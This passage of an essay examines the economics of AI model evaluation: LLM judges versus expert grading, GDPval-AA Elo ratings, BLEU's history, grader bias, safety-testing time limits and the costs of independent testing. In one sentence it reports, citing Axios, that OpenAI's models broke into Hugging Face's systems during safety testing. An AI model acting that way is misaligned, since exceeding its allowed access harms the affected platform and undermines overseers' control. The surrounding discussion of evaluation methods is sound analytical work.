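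The need to keep tasks secret has a similar effect. AutomationBench-AA, Harvey LAB-AA and the hard subset of CritPt all use private tasks, because a model could learn published ones in training. Each human grader who sees a task might leak it. A commercial LLM judge doesn't remove the risk entirely, since the tester has to send the task to the company that runs it.

The table separates these limits by asking what would happen if expert grading cost nothing.

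| What limits the test | Example | Would free expert grading remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The automated grader cannot process the work | GDPval's 12 ungradable tasks | Yes |
| The cheap grader overlooks faults | SWE-bench patches that maintainers would reject | Mostly, although maintainers also disagree |
| Very few people can judge the work | Kirgis and colleagues' two papers | Only partly |
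| The work needs people and equipment | The laboratory trial with 153 novices | No |
| Tasks are expensive to write | GDPval's 1,320 tasks | No |
| The material is private | Office work with personal data | No |
| Models already succeed | CritPt's 30 omitted problems | No |

The direct evidence that grading limited a test comes from a few testers' own statements. Patwardhan and colleagues cite cost as their reason for offering an automated grader that covers fewer tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues say they sampled two papers because of the work reviewing requires. METR's study shows that a cheap grader can miss faults that matter to users, but not that the grader was chosen for its price. Price may explain why the Artificial Analysis index uses no human graders, but so could a preference for reproducible scores.

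Better evidence would come from records of the tasks that testers considered and rejected, and why. OpenAI's list of 12 ungradable tasks is a small example, but it exists only because experts had already graded those tasks. Testers who plan from the start to use an automated grader may never write such tasks, so nobody can count them.

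## Do cheaper graders make testing more frequent and more rigorous?

Cheaper graders have made testing more frequent, but their effect on rigour is mixed. A tester can grade ten times as many answers for little extra money, but this does not reduce grader bias. On long tasks, the cost of running the models soon limits how much testing is affordable. Researchers in machine translation faced a similar trade-off more than twenty years ago.

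### BLEU and machine translation

Around 2000, developers of translation software changed their programs daily but could wait weeks or months for people to evaluate the results. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM thought this delay was holding back good ideas. In *BLEU* (2002), they proposed a program that measures how closely a machine translation matches professional translations of the same text.

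The program looks for matching sequences of one to four words. It credits a word only as often as the word appears in a single reference translation. If a reference contains "the" twice, the translation "the the the the the the the" therefore gets credit for two of its seven words. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on. BP, a penalty for short translations, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the references and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the references and c is the length of the translation. A translation half as long as the references has its score multiplied by about 0.37.

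In a test, BLEU scored five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial programs and two by people. Twenty judges, none of them professional translators, rated a sample. BLEU ranked the five sets in the same order as the judges did, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'.

A correlation this high is weaker evidence than it seems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one or two outliers can make an automatic scoring method look much better than it is. Suppose people rate four systems 1, 2, 3 and 20, and a program scores them 3, 2, 1 and 20. The correlation is 0.98, although the program reversed the order of the first three. The BLEU experiment had similar outliers, because its two human translators scored far above the three translation programs.

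Professional translators later showed where such scores fail. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), they marked the errors in ten translations of English news into German and ten of Chinese news into English. Most of the translations were by programs from a 2020 competition, and the rest were by people. The professionals ranked every human translation above every program's. For the Chinese texts, the competition had used crowd workers, who ranked the one human translation they saw below those of all eight programs.

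Most automatic scores agreed with the professionals better than the competition's raters did, but only when they were comparing programs with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order, so the average results convert as follows:

| Translations compared | English to German | Chinese to English |
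|---|---|---|
| Programs only | τ = 0.64, or 82% of pairs | τ = 0.44, or 72% of pairs |
| Programs and people | τ = 0.12, or 56% of pairs | τ = 0.16, or 58% of pairs |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. A likely reason for the drop is that good human translators often choose different words from the references, which lowers their scores when scoring is based on matching words.

Reliable rankings by experts remained expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that putting about 95% of system pairs in the same order as the full study would take 951 professional ratings per system for German and 3,720 for English.

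In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), Freitag, Rei and colleagues compared automatic scores with new expert ratings of news, social media, online shopping and chat texts. In the subtitle, they told researchers to stop using BLEU because newer scores based on neural networks were better. BLEU had given developers quick feedback for twenty years, but it took repeated expert studies to establish when they could rely on it.

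### GDPval without the experts

GDPval-AA does for office work what BLEU did for translation. Having OpenAI's experts grade one model on GDPval would cost about $170,000 at median wages. Artificial Analysis instead runs each model on the 220 public tasks and has LLM judges compare its products with other models' products. Each model gets an Elo rating, a number based on which opponents it beats. The chance that model A beats model B is

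1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time.

Artificial Analysis can therefore rank new models almost as fast as companies release them. Of the top 15 entries on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, 14 are for models released between September and November 2026. Those 14 entries cover ten separate models, some of them listed at more than one effort setting. Expert grading of all ten would cost about $1.7 million. Three part-time experts in each occupation would need about 18 weeks to grade these three months of releases, so they would fall further behind with every new model.

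Running the models costs much less than that. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that in early 2026, running Artificial Analysis' whole index cost $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the higher price, running it on ten models would cost about $25,000.

Rankings that are updated often can still be imprecise. The top three models have ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. The margin of error on the difference between two such ratings is about 37 points, and the first six entries are all within 36 points of each other. More comparisons by the judges would reduce this error only up to a point, because each model attempts each task once.

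Artificial Analysis changed the judges or the scale several times during 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Judge | Fixed point of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Apparently GPT-5 (medium) at 1000 |
| June to September | A panel of three leading models | Human experts at 1000 |
| September | A panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Human experts at 1000 |
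| Since late September or October | The same panel | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 |

The first change of judge happened because Google was withdrawing the old model. The firm also cut the test's weight in its index from 20% in June to 10% in September, then removed the test in October.

Only one of the panel's three judges decides each comparison, so the panel costs about the same as a single judge. If one judge is biased towards its own company's models by 12 percentage points and the other two are neutral, the panel's average bias is 4 points. But a panel does not reduce a bias that all three judges share, such as a bias towards polished formatting.

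### Has anyone checked GDPval-AA against experts?

There is little published evidence. According to *Artificial Analysis*, notes on an interview with the firm's founders, they tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively as a judge and found no tendency to favor its own answers. A judge without that bias can still disagree with experts, and the firm's description of how it grades GDPval-AA gives no rate of agreement with them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time on these tasks. Artificial Analysis' judges are newer and may do better.

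The human baseline in the second version shows why a check would be useful. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638, with human experts at 1000. By the Elo formula, Claude Opus 4.8 should beat a professional's work about 97.5% of the time. In the last comparisons that OpenAI's experts graded, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat professionals 70.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer and may be much better, but no expert grades support a figure as high as 97.5%.

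The firm's method of choosing comparisons could also make the human baseline imprecise. After a first round, it mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because these comparisons provide the most information. The information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first product wins, so an even match provides about ten times as much as one where a product has a 97.5% chance of winning. If the firm used the same rule for the human products, the best models would rarely have been compared with them directly, and the estimate of their lead over people would depend on a chain of comparisons involving other models.

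Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, criticised the test in June for its AI judges and its unclear human rating. The translation results give some support to this criticism, because automatic scores compared programs with each other fairly well but did little better than guessing once human work was included. LLM judges are far better than the translation scores of 2020 and may not have the same weakness, but testers most need expert grades when comparing people with models. The current version of GDPval-AA uses a model as its fixed point instead.

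### Testing before release

Safety testers may have only a short time to test a model before its release, whereas a public leaderboard can add it afterwards. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks. Expert grading on the scale of GDPval is impractical in that time because it takes up to 3,600 hours per model. A tester might need 90 experts working full time to finish in a week.

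Faster grading can't solve the other problems the testers described. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose a company lets a tester make 20 runs at a time, and each run takes six hours. The tester can complete 80 runs a day, or 400 in five days. A test with 220 tasks and three runs per task needs 660 runs, so it would not finish in five days even if grading were instant and free.

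Good tasks can also be too expensive to create. One company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a hacking test, in which models find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A program could probably check at almost no cost whether an attack works, but 20 such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million.

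The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes both fast and slow tests. The fast tests, called scalable evaluations, are automated, so the company can run them often. The slow tests, called deep dives, can include expert reviews and laboratory studies. A high enough score on a scalable evaluation indicates that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, and a deep dive then provides further evidence on whether it has.

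In such a system, an automated grader that is too lenient wastes the experts' time by giving harmless models high scores. If it is too harsh, a dangerous model may score below the threshold and never reach the experts. Harsh grading is a real possibility, since some recent LLM judges gave students' work marks more than 40 points below those of the teaching assistants. A tester can guard against missing a dangerous model by having experts also study a few models that scored below the threshold.

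Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. Axios describes one such case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Testing during training would require many more assessments. The research project Pythia saved 154 versions of each of 16 models, or 2,464 versions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a finding that testing every saved version can cost more than training the models. Experts could not grade that many versions, so frequent testing during training depends on automated graders.

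### More items, same bias

Cheap grading allows larger tests, which reduce random error but not grader bias. Suppose a model passes about half the items on a yes/no test, and the judge inflates every score by six points:

| Items | Typical random error | Typical total error | Chance that a 95% confidence interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 3.4 points | 6.9 points | 57% |
| 2,200 | 1.1 points | 6.1 points | Almost zero |

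The larger test is slightly more accurate but much more misleading, because the usual confidence interval covers only random error, not the grader's bias. With 220 items, the interval is wide enough to include the true score more than half the time, but with 2,200 it is so narrow that it almost always misses. A tester who spends the savings from cheap grading only on more items can make a test look more rigorous than it is. Spending some of the savings on expert grades to measure the bias would fix this.

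Bias matters less if the tester only wants to rank models. A program that writes "East Asian economy" loses BLEU points if all the references use "economy of East Asia", but Papineni and colleagues argued that such effects cancel when BLEU scores every system the same way.

The same argument applies to an LLM judge whose error rates are the same for every model. A judge that passes 90% of good memos and 20% of bad ones shrinks the gap between two models to 70% of its true size but keeps their order. The tester then needs about twice as many items (1/0.7²) to be equally sure of the order, which adds little expense if each grade costs a few cents.

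The argument fails when the judge's bias differs between two models by more than their true scores do. This is most likely when the work differs in style or origin, as human and machine translations do. Models from one company may be similar enough for the judge's bias to cancel out, but models from competing companies may not be.

### When the judge changes

A bias that cancels out when models are compared on the same day may not cancel out over time, because testers replace their judges. Suppose the old judge passes 90% of good memos and 20% of bad ones. Last year's model wrote good memos half the time, so it scored 55%. The new judge also passes 90% of good memos but only 10% of bad ones. This year's model writes good memos 56% of the time and scores 54.8%. Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that progress had stopped, even though the share of good memos rose by six points.

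GDPval-AA had a jump of this kind in June, when the judges, the scale and the agents' working conditions all changed. Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 in early June, then at 1638 and 1531 on the new scale. Both ratings fell by about 250 points although neither model had become worse. The gap between them hardly changed, and Claude Opus 4.8's expected win rate over GPT-5.5 went from 67% to 65%. It is therefore better to track progress on such a test by comparing models within one version of it.

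Ratings can also change within a version. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 in mid-June and about 1756 in July, because ratings are relative and shift as the firm adds models. The firm kept published index scores steady by using each model's rating from the day it joined the index, but models that joined in different months had been rated against different sets of models.

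The best way to change graders is to regrade every old answer with the new grader. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three ageing graders, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its agreement with human grades, and updated all published results at the same time. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points.

These changes in the index reflect larger changes on individual tests, because the index averages many tests. The three regraded tests made up 30% of the index, and a fourth test, which the firm updated the same day, made up another 14%. A rise of 2.7 points in the index requires an average rise of about six points on those four tests (2.7/0.44). In June, only one point separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5, so a model that kept its old grades could easily have been ranked wrongly.

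Replacing the tests has an even greater effect. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on the August version of the index and 51 on the September version, which contained harder tests. Cheap grading makes such updates practical because the firm can retest current models within weeks. It also makes a long series of scores on one fixed test hard to find.

### The cost of running the model

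Once grading is cheap, running the model often becomes the main expense. In PaperBench, replacing experts with the LLM judge cuts the total cost of one pass through the 20 papers from about $32,000 to $9,320. About $8,000 of the remaining cost pays for running the agent, so making the judge free would reduce it by only another 14%.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests. That averages less than $2 per run, but it paid for only one attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight attempts at each task would cost about $320,000.

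Repeated attempts show how consistently an agent succeeds, which a single attempt can't. The article cites a customer service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. The rate would have stayed at 60% if the agent always solved the same tasks, and fallen to 1.7% (0.6⁸) if it had an independent 60% chance on every task. The 25% result means that the agent is reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which matters to a company that wants to leave it unsupervised.

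How much repeats improve the average score depends on how much the agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and succeeds on 60. The score has a typical error of 4.9 points. If the agent has the same 60% chance on every task, eight attempts per task reduce the error to 1.7 points. If it always solves some tasks and always fails the others, repeats don't reduce the error, and new tasks would be a better use of the money.

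The cost of a run also depends on the software that gives the model tools and limits how many steps it can take. In one test of web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% and cost $1,577 with one such program, while GPT-5 scored 42% and cost $171 with another. To find out which model is better, a tester should ideally try each one with several of these programs, which multiplies the number of runs again.

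A cheaper grader would make almost no difference to a test that requires the agent to train another model on every attempt. MLE-Bench, for example, gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions, and one pass costs about $5,500. Three passes by each of six models would cost almost $100,000 before any grading.

### Smaller tests

Testers can also save money by using fewer items. This works very well for static tests, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work on HELM, a set of 42 tests that cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers found they could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models almost the same way. One of their methods first tests every model with little computing, then uses more only on the best ones.

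Another method, tinyBenchmarks, reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The typical error for a random sample of 100 questions can be up to five points. The method does better because it uses earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. It then picks questions that represent the rest.

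Agent tests are much harder to shrink. The best method in the article keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because tasks that nearly every model passes or fails do little to distinguish between models. This cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the models' ranking. Each remaining task still requires a long run, and its result may change on the next attempt. For tests that involve training a model, the article lists no general method for reducing the cost.

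| Type of test | Example and full cost | Possible reduction | Cost after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | HELM, about $100,000 for 30 models | 100 to 200 times | $500 to $1,000 |
| Agents | Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about $320,000 with eight attempts | 2 to 3.5 times | $91,000 to $160,000 |
| Training a model | MLE-Bench, almost $100,000 for six models | None known | Almost $100,000 |

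The last column is only an illustration, because researchers measured the reductions on particular sets of tests. A smaller test can also keep models in the same order but change their scores. If a tester drops the easiest and hardest tasks, a model's score no longer shows how much of the original work it can do. The selection also needs updating, because tasks that were of medium difficulty for last year's models may be easy for this year's.

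A shorter test leaves more money for grading each answer. At $100 per answer, expert grading would cost $1.4 million for 14,000 questions but $10,000 for 100. So for static tests, testers can spend some of the savings on checking the grading instead of adding questions.

### Who can still afford independent testing?

AI companies can easily pay for these tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $320,000 would be less than 1% of that. For a university group, it can exceed the whole project's budget. Running six models on PaperBench three times each would cost about $168,000, including the LLM judge. According to the article, academics, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems.

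The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already had to trade frequency for rigour. It reportedly paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability, because the results of single runs were too noisy. Specialist firms such as Artificial Analysis can still test new models quickly, partly because they use automated graders throughout and run many tasks only once.

Independent testers could save a lot by sharing their results in full. One researcher spent $46,000 independently reproducing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, slightly more than the original had cost. Most testers publish only a final score, so others have to pay for the same runs again. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, has created a common format for publishing individual results. If testers also publish the models' complete work, a second team can have experts grade a sample of it without paying for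 any runs. For PaperBench, this would save about $400 per attempt, though the expert's time would still cost three times that. Publishing the work may reveal the tasks, so it suits public tests better than private ones.

Even with a free and perfect grader, a tester would still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies provide this access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited access.
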